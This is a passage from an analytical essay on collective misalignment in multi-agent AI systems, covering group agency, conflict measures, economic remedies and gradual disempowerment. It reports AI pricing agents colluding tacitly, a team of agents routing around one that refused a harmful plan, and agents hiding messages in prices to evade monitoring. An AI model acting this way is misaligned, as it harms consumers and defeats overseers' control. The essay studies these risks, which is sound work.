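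| Loss of welfare for affected people | A list of those people and a way to weigh their gains and losses | Sellers with different owners match one another's high prices | A factory fire causes a shortage although the agents ration supplies well |
| A group agent's pursuit of a bad goal | A collective with beliefs and goals of its own | A team works around a member that refuses to help with a harmful plan | Forty clinics cause a shortage without forming a group agent |
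| A stable tendency towards an outcome that resists correction | A way to disturb the collective and see whether it returns | High prices come back after every price cut | A group keeps returning to the right answer |

### Purposes, defaults and welfare

When one operator runs the whole collective, the natural standard is the purpose the operator states for it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the term "vertical alignment" for the fit between the goals of the parts and the goal of the whole. But the goal of the whole rarely settles everything the parts do, so two parts at the same level can clash even while both serve it. In the paper's example, a chef and an assistant both want a good dinner, but the assistant salts the food during preparation and the chef, unaware of this, salts it again. We can easily say that the kitchen failed because the restaurant's purpose is clear.

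The operator's purpose may itself be the problem. If one company runs the pricing agents of three shops and wants them to overcharge, high prices fulfil its purpose, but the customers had no say in that purpose.

A collective can be judged against a default even if it has no operator. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* compares a group with its own "natural coordination behavior", the opinion it reaches from an even start. Großmann describes the same study as comparing agents with their individual default positions. These two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. In the naming game, groups running on Llama 3.1 reversed the preference their members had alone, but this was how groups of those agents normally behave.

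Researchers can measure either baseline without deciding which outcome is better. But a group then counts as misaligned even if it corrects its members' mistakes. Some collectives also have no useful individual baseline. A seller alone in a market is a monopolist, so healthy competition would count as a departure from what each seller would do alone.

A welfare standard avoids these problems because it depends on what happens to people. Carichon and colleagues propose a demanding version for single agents, which they call holistic alignment. An agent meets it if its objectives fit those of other agents on shared tasks, it respects the balance and variety of users' preferences and values, and it ensures humanity's well-being. No purchasing agent can ensure humanity's well-being. In their earthquake example, no plan can serve both governments' citizens first, so a strict reading of the definition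 would make the aid agents misaligned whatever they did. Carichon and colleagues accept that an optimal solution may not exist with several objectives.

A looser version would call a collective misaligned when its members' interactions leave people worse off. This includes the sellers that matched one another's prices but excludes the factory fire, because the agents' interactions did not cause that shortage. But someone still has to weigh gains against losses. When a cheaper shop opens, its customers gain and the owner of the shop next door loses, and few people would call that misalignment. The standard also has to be set beforehand, as with a single agent.

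### Can a group have a goal of its own?

Some collectives may have goals in the same sense that a person does. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts something as an intentional agent if it meets three conditions. It has states that represent how things are and work as beliefs, it has states that represent how it would like things to be and work as goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. These conditions don't require a brain, so a company or a court could meet them.

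List argues that some groups really are agents. If we cannot explain a group's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has goals. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating each firm as an agent that maximizes profit, and scholars of international relations treat states in a similar way. We accept gravity on the same grounds, because our best explanations need it. List excludes groups whose behaviour we can explain just as well without attributing goals to the group, such as the pedestrians on a street. Workers on strike do not form a group agent merely by striking either, even though they act together and share an intention, because each worker's own goals explain the strike.

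A group's goals can differ from a summary of its members' goals, and a simple vote shows why. Suppose three AI agents vote on whether a clinic should order early. The clinic's rule is to order early only if the supplier is running low (p) and demand is about to rise (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

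A group can contradict itself even when each agent's answers are consistent. For example, one majority may accept p, another accept q, and a third reject "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) explain that it illustrates a theorem they had proved two years earlier. The theorem shows that no procedure for combining people's judgments on connected questions can always give consistent results and meet certain minimal conditions. These conditions include treating all voters alike and deciding each proposition only by the votes on it.

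The group can stay consistent by voting only on p and q and letting the answer to "p and q" follow, but it then orders early although two of its three members think it should not. Suppose there is also a third requirement, r. If A rejects only p, B rejects only q and C rejects only r, each requirement passes by two votes to one, and the group orders early even though all three agents believe that the conditions for doing so are not met.

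A tester who examined each agent separately could not predict this decision without also knowing the voting procedure. The theorem removes one reason for thinking that groups of AI agents cannot have goals of their own, because a group that reasons consistently may have to hold views that its members do not. It does not show that such groups do have their own goals.

Even when a group agent clearly exists, its goals may not explain a failure. In 1987, the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but List reports that the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. He argues that the law can avoid such gaps in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible. The company was a group agent that failed to meet the obvious target of carrying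 its passengers safely, but it had no goal of sinking ships, so a definition of misalignment based on bad goals would not fit this case.

### When attributing a goal improves prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether something has goals. We take the intentional stance towards a thing when we assume that it has beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly given them. The thing counts as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", in Dennett's words, quoted by List. A chess program passes because we can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, but a volcano fails because we can predict its behaviour better using physics. For Dennett, having goals just means passing this test, while List treats passing only as good evidence that the three conditions hold.

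Attributing a goal to a collective is justified only if it predicts something that we could not predict as easily from the members. We can test this by blocking the usual route to an outcome, since something that pursues a goal will tend to look for another. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, the team found another route by leaving out any agent that refused to help. An observer who assumed that the team wanted to deliver a profitable plan would probably have predicted this.

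The same test gives a different result for the forty clinics. If they collectively wanted to empty the wholesaler, they would look for another way to do it once its stock level was hidden. If each agent is only reacting to the published stock level, hiding it should slow the rush. The second prediction is much more plausible, so attributing a goal to the clinics as a group would mislead us.

Pricing agents are harder to classify. When Anthropic removed their private channel, the agents kept prices high by reading the public listings. Each agent's own wish for profit predicts this persistence about as well as a group goal does, so the agents may be more like List's strikers than like a firm. Other collectives may be too erratic for the test to work, because a goal that changes with the order in which agents interact predicts little. Großmann cites experiments by Bajaj and colleagues in which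 changing that order substantially altered the agents' collective decisions, although the models and prompts stayed the same.

We need a standard to compare a group's goals with before we can call the group misaligned. Having a goal is not enough, since a charity has goals too.

### Stable outcomes without a goal

A collective without beliefs or desires can still return to the same outcome after a disturbance, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. An experimenter can test for this by pushing the collective away from the outcome and seeing whether it returns. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues studied pass this test. Their prices gradually rose again after a price cut, so a regulator who forced one seller to lower its price for a week would have achieved little.

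Resistance to change can also be good. In the opinion experiment, the group went back to supporting renewable energy once the stubborn agents were gone, which is what we would want if those agents had been spreading a falsehood. Some harmful outcomes, however, are unstable. The antibiotic shortage might end within a month and never happen again, but patients would still have gone without their medicine. An outcome's stability indicates how hard it will be to change, but we need another standard to decide whether to change it.

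### One operator or many

Whether a collective has an obvious target depends largely on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organization governs every agent. In the second, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues use the tiers to work out who can act when something goes wrong, but they also indicate where a target could come from.

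An organization that runs all the agents can set the target itself, although outsiders may object to it. When several organizations share an environment, the obvious source is the rules they have agreed on, but these may only forbid certain conduct and not cover the overall result. For example, a marketplace could ban sellers from discussing prices, and the sellers could then match one another's public prices without breaking the rule. In an open population, no operator or agreement covers everyone, so the target has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the law, a public authority or the people affected.

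A collective with no common purpose can form before anyone decides to build one. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. But agents that work for different employees may already be using the same documents, calendars and code, and consumers' agents have begun to use companies' customer services. So even within one organization, agents may serve people who want different things.

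### Measuring conflict across a population

If a population has no common goal, we can at least measure how much its members' goals conflict. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, do this separately for each issue, which they call a problem area. In its basic form, their measure is the probability that two randomly chosen members, human or AI, hold incompatible goals on that issue. They also weight each conflict by how much the issue matters to the pair. For one issue, the score is the average over all pairs of

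c × √(w₁w₂),

where c is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the two goals are incompatible, and w₁ and w₂ are the importance that each member gives to the issue, also from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average across issues.

Kierans and colleagues illustrate this with a shop, its customer and an AI system that recommends products. On groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the shop wants profit and the system tries to maximize the bill. These goals mostly fit together, so each pair gets a conflict score of 0.1. On household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, and the conflict between customer and recommender rises to 0.9. The final misalignment scores are 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. The example shows how the same parties can be aligned on one issue and misaligned on another. The researchers chose the inputs themselves,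 so the figures show how the formula works but do not measure a real shop.

The score measures how divided a population is, not how badly things turn out. Suppose 3 sellers want high prices and 97 buyers want low ones, everyone cares fully about the issue, and the two goals are incompatible. Most random pairs consist of two buyers, who agree, so the score is about 0.06. With 50 sellers and 50 buyers, it is about 0.51. But three sellers could probably keep prices high more easily than fifty could. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power, treats goals as fixed at one moment, and does not assess whether an agent's actions turn out well for that agent.

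The score also depends on how the goals are worded, because the formula sets the conflict between identical goals to zero. If every purchasing agent has the goal "keep my clinic supplied", the forty clinics score 0 even while they empty the wholesaler. If the goals are instead "keep clinic 1 supplied", "keep clinic 2 supplied" and so on, they conflict as soon as the antibiotic runs short.

Averaging across issues can hide a serious conflict. Another of the researchers' examples covers eight issues between pedestrians and self-driving cars, from hitting a pedestrian to driving at the wrong speed. If there are equal numbers of pedestrians and cars and their goals conflict completely, the formula gives about 0.35 for pedestrian collisions but only about 0.11 overall, because the other issues have lower weights. A regulator who saw only the overall score might conclude there was little to worry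 about.

### Does the problem return at every level?

Großmann argues that defining alignment for groups only shifts the difficulty. Developers test a model's alignment partly to show that it is safe to deploy. If aligned models can form a misaligned group, that test is not enough, and the group must be tested too. But people and institutions will respond to what the group does, so a group that passes its test may still produce bad results for society. Alignment therefore has to be established again for society as a whole.

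Predictive policing shows how a failure can appear in a system as a whole. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on programs that send police to areas with more recorded crime. Officers there observe more crime, the program learns from their records, and it sends still more officers. This loop can run out of control even if officers record crime accurately wherever they are. Someone who checked the program only against its records might find nothing wrong, because the program influences which crimes are recorded.

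The argument shows that passing a test at one level does not guarantee passing at the next, but the lower-level tests are still useful. Engineers still test an aircraft's parts, even though good parts can make a bad aircraft and the whole must be tested too. The argument does not establish how often alignment fails to carry over between levels. Großmann notes that studies of misaligned groups use different notions of alignment, and that none shows its agents were perfectly aligned at the start. He also accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. For example, a health authority that only wants its clinics to have antibiotics can set that target and test for it without defining a good society.

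A broader target needs some way to settle disagreements. Gabriel and Keeling, whose reply Großmann discusses, accept that people hold different values and propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. This could give an open population a target even if none of its members holds that goal. Großmann finds the proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That may still be progress, since people who want different outcomes often accept the same court or election.

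As the discursive dilemma shows, majority votes on connected questions can produce contradictory demands. A fair process therefore also needs a rule for which votes take priority, and different rules can lead to different targets. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* proposes a more modest standard, that participants in a network be able to see and contest the hierarchies that form among them. That standard could apply even to the shared canvas, where there was no right picture.

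### What a usable definition must state

Others can check a claim of collective misalignment only if we state whose standard we are using, who and what is inside the boundary, which period we are judging, and what we are comparing the result with. For the antibiotic shortage, we might use the health authority's requirement that every clinic can fill its prescriptions, include the forty clinics, their patients and the wholesaler, and judge the four weeks after the late delivery. We might compare the result with what would have happened after the same late delivery if every clinic had placed a fixed weekly order. The system is then misaligned if patients go without antibiotics they would have received under fixed orders.

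Changing any of these choices can change the verdict. Selling its whole stock may be a success by the wholesaler's standard. If the boundary includes only the clinics that ordered first, there was no shortage. Over a full year, the scare might lead the wholesaler to keep a larger reserve and so prevent a worse shortage. If a dozen clinics would also have run out of antibiotics under fixed orders because of the late delivery, the agents may only have changed which clinics ran out.

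The standard also needs to specify which date's preferences and values it uses, because AI systems can change the preferences and values by which people judge them. Großmann calls this effect performative target shift. For example, patients who have grown used to waiting for medicine might stop complaining. In a survey a year later, they might rate the purchasing agents as acceptable because the shortages those agents caused had lowered their standards.

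## Is system-level misalignment more than externalities and coordination failure?

An economist could describe the antibiotic shortage in terms of externalities and coordination failure. A clinic that orders early gets all the benefit of its extra stock, while the other thirty-nine bear most of the added risk of running out. This is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in choosing it. The rush was also a coordination failure if every clinic would have done better had they all kept to their usual orders. A coordination failure is an outcome worse for all participants than another they could have reached by acting together. Both ideas are much older than AI agents, and economists have remedies for both, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what the term "system-level misalignment" adds.

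### Taxes, bargains and shared pastures

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Suppose an early order is worth $50 to the clinic that places it and costs the other clinics $80. Without a tax, the clinic places the order, and the clinics together lose $30. With a surcharge of $80, the clinic would order early only when doing so was worth more than $80 to it, for example during an outbreak. Whoever sets the surcharge has to estimate the harm but doesn't need to know what any purchasing agent wants.

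Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal, since stopping the early order would cost the first clinic $50. If the law is clear about who has the right to decide, and bargaining is free, the clinics will reach the better outcome whoever holds that right, and the law will determine only who pays. If the first clinic has the right to order early, the others can pay it $60 to wait. If the others have the right to stop it, it can't offer them enough to change their minds. But Coase stressed that bargaining usually costs something, and forty clinics could hardly negotiate over every order.

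AI agents might make such bargains easy, but the gains could go to whoever has the better agent. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran for 69 employees, in which Claude agents did all the buying and selling. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with weaker agents got worse deals but rated their deals almost exactly as fair as everyone else rated theirs.

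The overuse of a shared resource is often called the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. A herder who adds an animal to a common pasture keeps all the proceeds but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so each herder adds animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought the solution was private ownership or coercion that the users agree to. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) found communities that had shared pastures and irrigation for centuries without private ownership or state control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026), Ostrom showed that such communities sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution. Hardin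 later accepted that his argument applied only to an unmanaged commons.

### The price of anarchy on two roads

Economists and computer scientists can also calculate how much uncoordinated choices worsen an outcome. In a modern version of Pigou's example, two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of travellers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, x becomes 1 and every journey lasts an hour.

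Now suppose a planner sends a share x of the travellers along the narrow road and the rest along the wide one. The average journey takes

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

hours. This is lowest when x is ½, which gives an average of ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, here 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3, however large the network, if the time on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. When congestion builds up more steeply, the loss can be much greater. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, for example, the ratio is about 2.15, and higher powers raise it without limit.

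A toll equivalent to half an hour would produce the best split. With half the travellers on the narrow road, each of them spends half an hour driving and pays a toll worth another half hour, so the wide road is just as attractive. Counting the toll, everyone still gives up the equivalent of an hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, and travellers benefit only if someone returns it to them.

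The numbers would be the same even if each traveller had a navigation agent that served them perfectly. The method also applies to the five agents that overloaded a shared server in Huang and colleagues' simulation. If each agent wants as much computing power as possible, their price of anarchy is 2.

Economists can also distinguish harms that need a remedy from harms that don't. When a shop loses income to a cheaper neighbour, they call the loss a pecuniary externality, an effect that works only through prices. In a competitive market, that is no reason to intervene. The rush at the wholesaler did more than move money around, because patients went without medicine.

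If a surcharge is impractical, the law can make a clinic pay for the harm afterwards, or a regulator can cap orders. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that caps tend to work better than taxes when a slight excess does great harm and the regulator is unsure what the activity is worth to those doing it. Even some critics of current AI research accept most of this. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) agree that economists and game theorists already know these dynamics matter, but object that most AI research treats them as rare exceptions.

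### When nobody's interests conflict

An externality requires someone whose interests the decision-maker ignores, but agents on one team can fail while all wanting the same thing. The groups in Anthropic's hidden-profile tests lost facts this way, and Shen and colleagues' software teams lost requirements. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same weakness in the Village, a community of AI agents. The agents write onboarding guides but don't point newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later have to learn again, though no agent gains anything from this.

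Economists do have a theory for agents that share a goal. Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book, is used to work out which rules for acting and communicating would best serve the goal when team members know different things. Even a team whose members fully share a goal can get stuck with a worse outcome than it could reach. Suppose two coding agents both save their work in an old file format, which is worth 1 to the team. If both switched to a new format, the team would get 2. If only one switched, their work would be incompatible and the team would get 0, so neither agent can improve the result alone. This is an ordinary coordination failure, so the absence of conflict does not by itself put a case outside the scope of economics.

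The Village is harder to explain this way, because even one agent reading the old guides would help immediately. We can use team theory to calculate what the guides are worth to ideal members, but it doesn't predict that real agents will leave them unread. Explaining that requires knowing what language models attend to.

Principal-agent models explain a different part of the problem: how someone who delegates a task can motivate a worker whose actions or knowledge are partly hidden. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a worker who is paid for easily measured results will neglect the rest of the job. Developers might teach a similar neglect if training rewards finished work more reliably than restraint. But this doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 refused the predatory lending request when it worked alone but helped write the plan when it worked in a team. The two cases differed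 in how information and responsibility were divided, which is closer to team theory.

Collusion presents the opposite difficulty. The sellers coordinate too well, so it is not a coordination failure among them. *Institutional AI* describes collusion as successful optimization of the agents' own objectives, which leave out the welfare of the wider system. But the long-standing economic analysis of monopoly already accounts for both the transfer from buyers to sellers and the waste. Suppose sellers charge 15 for an item that costs them 10. A buyer who would have paid 20 loses 5 and the sellers gain 5, which is the transfer. A buyer who would have paid only 12 goes without, so a possible gain of 2 is wasted.

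Competition law is less well prepared for agents that keep prices high without any agreement. Baronchelli points out that nobody authorizes the going terms that emerge from thousands of bargains, even when people have authorized their agents to strike each one. Economists have long called high prices without an agreement "tacit collusion", but the law lacks a rule for it.

### When the system changes what people want

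Efficiency calculations usually take people's preferences as given, which is a problem if AI systems can change them, as Großmann warns. Suppose a reserve that lets every patient collect medicine on the same day costs $6 per patient. Patients value same-day collection at $10 now, but at only $4 after a year of queues caused by the purchasing agents. The reserve is then worth its cost if judged by patients' original preferences, but not if judged by their changed ones.

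People's judgment can change in a similar way. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a hospital in which junior radiologists train on scans that an AI system has marked, while senior ones lose the habit of working without it. Doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from those confirmations. Eventually, nobody may be able to tell independently whether the system is performing well.

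Economists have also studied changing preferences. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that many apparent changes of taste are changes in experience or circumstances, while the underlying tastes stay constant. Samuel Bowles, by contrast, argued in 1998 that markets and other institutions shape what people want. Either theory could help predict how the patients' figure falls from $10 to $4, but deciding which figure should count requires a value judgment.

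A target fixed beforehand, like the health authority's, avoids part of this trouble, and the habit of naming one is an advantage of talking about alignment. But the trouble isn't specific to systems, because a single persuasive agent can also change people's preferences.

### Agents that owners can edit and copy

Since developers can edit an agent's motives, they may not need to change its incentives. On the two roads, a navigation agent could count the delay it causes others as if it were its own. When the travellers are evenly split, one more traveller on the narrow road spends half an hour there and adds a total of half an hour to everyone else's journeys. An agent that counted the full hour would behave as if it were paying the toll, without anyone having to collect one.

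But travellers might not want to buy a considerate agent. If half of them had one, they would spend an hour on the wide road while the rest took half an hour on the narrow one. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, give a similar example in which a hundred fishing boats receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a catch. The captains who turned back may be less willing to do so next time. Bariach and Law argue that values can similarly put an agent at a disadvantage against agents that lack them.

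Economists know this problem as strategic delegation. Since the 1980s, they have studied how a firm can gain by giving its manager a goal other than profit, because rivals then react differently. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025), a research agenda based partly on game theory, likewise lists the choice of language model as a strategic decision to study. Editing agents is therefore an additional remedy, but the incentive problem reappears among the people who choose the agents. A regulator or a dominant supplier might solve it by requiring the same change in every agent.

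Ostrom's villages could punish a neighbour who took too much because that neighbour would still be there the next year. But Törnberg notes that operators can copy or replace an AI agent or change its identity, which weakens reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce. Similarly, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a court must find out which AI caused a harm before holding anyone accountable, and that even a "single" agent may be several instances of different models.

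People on the internet can also change names, and in 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the problems this causes. When new identities are free, communities have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, even the honest ones. Charging for new identities can reduce the problem. For AI agents, the more direct answer is to hold the operator responsible and record which agent did what, as Törnberg recommends. That works well when one operator's agents did the damage, but less well when the agents of forty clinics each added a small, reasonable order.

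The economist's remedies also need someone to apply them. A health authority that uses a language model to set the surcharge on early orders may repeat the purchasing agents' mistake, especially if the agents use the same model. Even the clearest law works only while police, judges and presidents cooperate with it, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that draws on the economist Kaushik Basu. Leonid Hurwicz, who helped to found the theory of designing economic rules, devoted his 2007 Nobel lecture to the question of who guards the guardians. So economists recognize the problem, but a standard analysis of an externality assumes a government that can levy the tax.

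### Does a system-level fact need its own name?

A sceptic might accept these complications and still insist that a system consists only of its members. Methodological individualism is the view that we should explain social events by what individuals do and why. John Watkins, who defended it in the 1950s, held that an explanation reaches "rock bottom" only when it is given in terms of people's dispositions, beliefs and situations. On this view, the rush at the wholesaler is just forty agents' orders and the reasons for them.

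The naming game only seems to refute this. Baronchelli, who helped design it, says that an observer could inspect every agent and miss the preference that ends up governing the group. But Flint and colleagues' simulations showed that the group's preference was predictable from individual agents' recorded responses together with the rules of the game.

The rules are essential, though. In 1955, the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum argued that we cannot explain even a simple withdrawal of money without the concept of a bank. A description of only the customer's and the cashier's behaviour would leave out what makes it a withdrawal. Similarly, the pairing rule and the payoffs in the naming game are not part of any agent. A moderate individualist can accept this by counting the rules as part of each individual's situation. The two sides then agree on the facts and disagree mainly about which description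 to call fundamental.

A name for a fact about a group can be useful even when the fact reduces to individuals and rules. Different individuals can produce the same result, as when Schelling's households had different demands but ended up with nearly the same map. It may also be possible to change the result without knowing much about the individuals. The price of anarchy is a good example of such a name, since it depends on the roads and the traffic and is not a property of any driver. An economist who uses that term can't object to "system-level misalignment" merely because what it describes reduces to individuals and rules.

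A better objection is that the term is redundant, and the answer depends on the stated target. Suppose the wholesaler auctions its remaining antibiotics, and the richest clinics buy them all. The auction may be efficient in that each packet goes to the clinic willing to pay most. The bidders coordinated well, and they affected the losing clinics only by raising the price. But patients at the poorer clinics go without, and the system misses the health authority's target. Economists would treat this as a question of distribution and might recommend giving the poorer clinics money. "System-level misalignment" covers both this case and the rush because it compares the result with a target, which need not be efficiency.

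This breadth also limits the term, which, like "fever", indicates that something has gone wrong but not why. Anyone who wants to fix the shortage still has to find out whether the cause was harm to others, lost information, market power or an unfair distribution of money, and economics is often the best place to look.

### Which remedy for which diagnosis?

Each cause has its own usual remedy.

| Diagnosis | Usual remedy | For the forty clinics |
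|---|---|---|
| A cost that falls on others | Tax, liability or a cap | A surcharge on early orders |
| Several stable outcomes, some of them bad | A common rule | An agreement to keep orders steady after a late delivery |
| Information that fails to reach the right member | Shared records and clear responsibility | A forecast based on all forty clinics' planned orders |
| One agent's bad aim | Retraining or replacement | Little effect, since no clinic's agent is hoarding |
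| An unfair distribution | Subsidies or guaranteed shares | A minimum supply for each clinic |

Recent proposals for AI institutions draw on several rows at once. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues start with the commons, arguing that agents sharing code, databases and computing power face the same problems as herders sharing a pasture. They collect remedies from fields including law, networking and anthropology, but note that societies have also used such tools to run coercive regimes.

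*Institutional AI* comes closest to economics because it treats safety as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that chooses rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. Its main tool is a governance graph, which sets out who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how to record and review evidence. The graph is meant to make compliance each agent's best choice, even when training has left an agent with a hidden bad goal, so the proposal addresses both kinds of misalignment. But a penalty deters only if someone detects the offence, and the paper warns that agents may hide messages in ordinary prices or product descriptions.

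Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, worry that a network of specialized agents could together reach general intelligence, even though no single member has it. They propose four layers of protection: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer independently missed a tenth of dangerous cases, only one case in 10,000 would get past all four. If they all missed the same cases, four layers would be no better than one. Tomašev and colleagues say their approach depends on failures being largely uncorrelated, a condition that is hard to meet if several layers use the same models.

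They would also keep agent markets apart from the open internet and have people check the agents' outputs before those outputs affect the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that the degree of separation should vary by sector, with stricter testing where the risk is higher. Separation could contain a dangerous experiment, but purchasing agents are useful only if they buy real medicine. Checking orders one at a time would not have stopped the rush either, because any clinic manager would have approved each order. To spot the rush, a person would have needed to see all forty clinics' orders together.

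Trivedi and colleagues put more weight on how developers train and test agents. They want tests in which the other participants adapt, because customers, rivals and regulators react to an agent and a standard benchmark does not. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Testing a purchasing agent with thirty-nine others that responded to its orders might have revealed the rush before any clinic used it. In their opening example, restaurant-booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. This is less convincing as a failure of aligned agents, because most people would object to a single agent doing it.

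Bariach and Law want as much effort put into the conditions under which agents interact as into aligning individual models. They also call training safe agents essential, and none of these proposals would abandon it. The dispute is about how to divide money and attention, and so far there is little evidence to settle it. Törnberg suggests gathering some by placing matched populations of the same agents under different rules and comparing the results. He describes MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents, as one place to try this. In one scheme he discusses, operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them when their agents submit papers. This would make operators share the work of reviewing, but he expects it could also encourage superficial reviews and collusion, so the rules would need testing.

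The proposals differ on whose aims the rules should serve. *Institutional AI* defines system-level alignment by the preferences of the "human modellers". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that humans should have a say in the values of agent institutions as long as humans bear the consequences, even if AI systems eventually design and run those institutions. Törnberg adds that the people in authority must answer to those affected. In the antibiotic market, this would mean giving patients a say as well as clinics, since forty clinics could agree on a rule that suited them all but left some patients without medicine.

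## Would well-aligned AI keep institutions serving people?

A rule that suits forty clinics can leave out their patients, but patients still have some influence over a health system because they pay taxes to fund it, vote for the politicians who run it and work in its hospitals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people in ways like these, and that people will lose this influence as AI takes over their work. The paper argues that this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

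### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They claim that today's institutions broadly produce what people prefer, not that they are just. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because institutions depend on them. An institution that runs on human labour and thought has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it.

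If AI does the work, institutions no longer depend on people to do it, and some of the deliberate ways people influence institutions also lose force. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that no longer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose the ability to influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently, and that this could even lead to extinction. That end point is far more speculative than the first steps towards it.

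### How cheaper medicine could lead to lower wages

Suppose every AI agent gives its user accurate advice, and the owner of the antibiotic wholesaler asks one to cut costs. The agent finds that AI can do the work of the buyers and clerks, so the owner lets them go, and medicine gets cheaper. Rival wholesalers lose customers and ask their own agents for the same savings. Young people see the jobs disappearing and stop training for them, which makes firms even more reliant on AI. As other industries follow, wages make up a smaller share of national income and households have less to spend. Manufacturers then ask their agents which products will earn the most, and the agents recommend making fewer goods for households and more equipment for data centres.

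Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. At that share, workers in an economy that produces 100 units of income would earn 60. If AI tripled output to 300 but the wage share fell to 5%, they would earn 15. Wages would have dropped by three quarters while the economy was booming by the usual measures. But a 25% tax on the other 285 units would raise about 71. If the government gave that to the workers, they would have about 86, more than they started with.

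So automation doesn't have to make people poor. Kulveit and colleagues accept this. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less control over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The outcome depends heavily on who owns the machines and whether governments share out the proceeds.

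Wage figures from the next few years may not be enough to judge the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues. In a simplified model they present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so rising wages would fit both their forecast and a much more optimistic one.

### A government that no longer needs taxpayers

Suppose AI companies pay most of a country's taxes. The finance minister asks an AI adviser which spending would raise the most revenue. When workers paid most of the taxes, schools and clinics were good investments, but now the adviser correctly recommends power stations. The interior minister asks for software that predicts unrest, and it works well enough to replace many police officers. Those officers might have refused to break up a peaceful protest, but the software does what the ministry asks. Elections continue, but the government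 can ignore voters and still raise revenue and maintain order.

Many people would say that a well-aligned AI should refuse to help suppress peaceful protest. The finance adviser is the more revealing part of this example because few people would object to an AI giving honest advice about revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with research on rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so the effect of such income may depend heavily on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives.

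Using one institution to repair another can also create new problems. The tax in the wage example would protect households' incomes, but it would make households dependent on the state at a time when the state needed them less and less.

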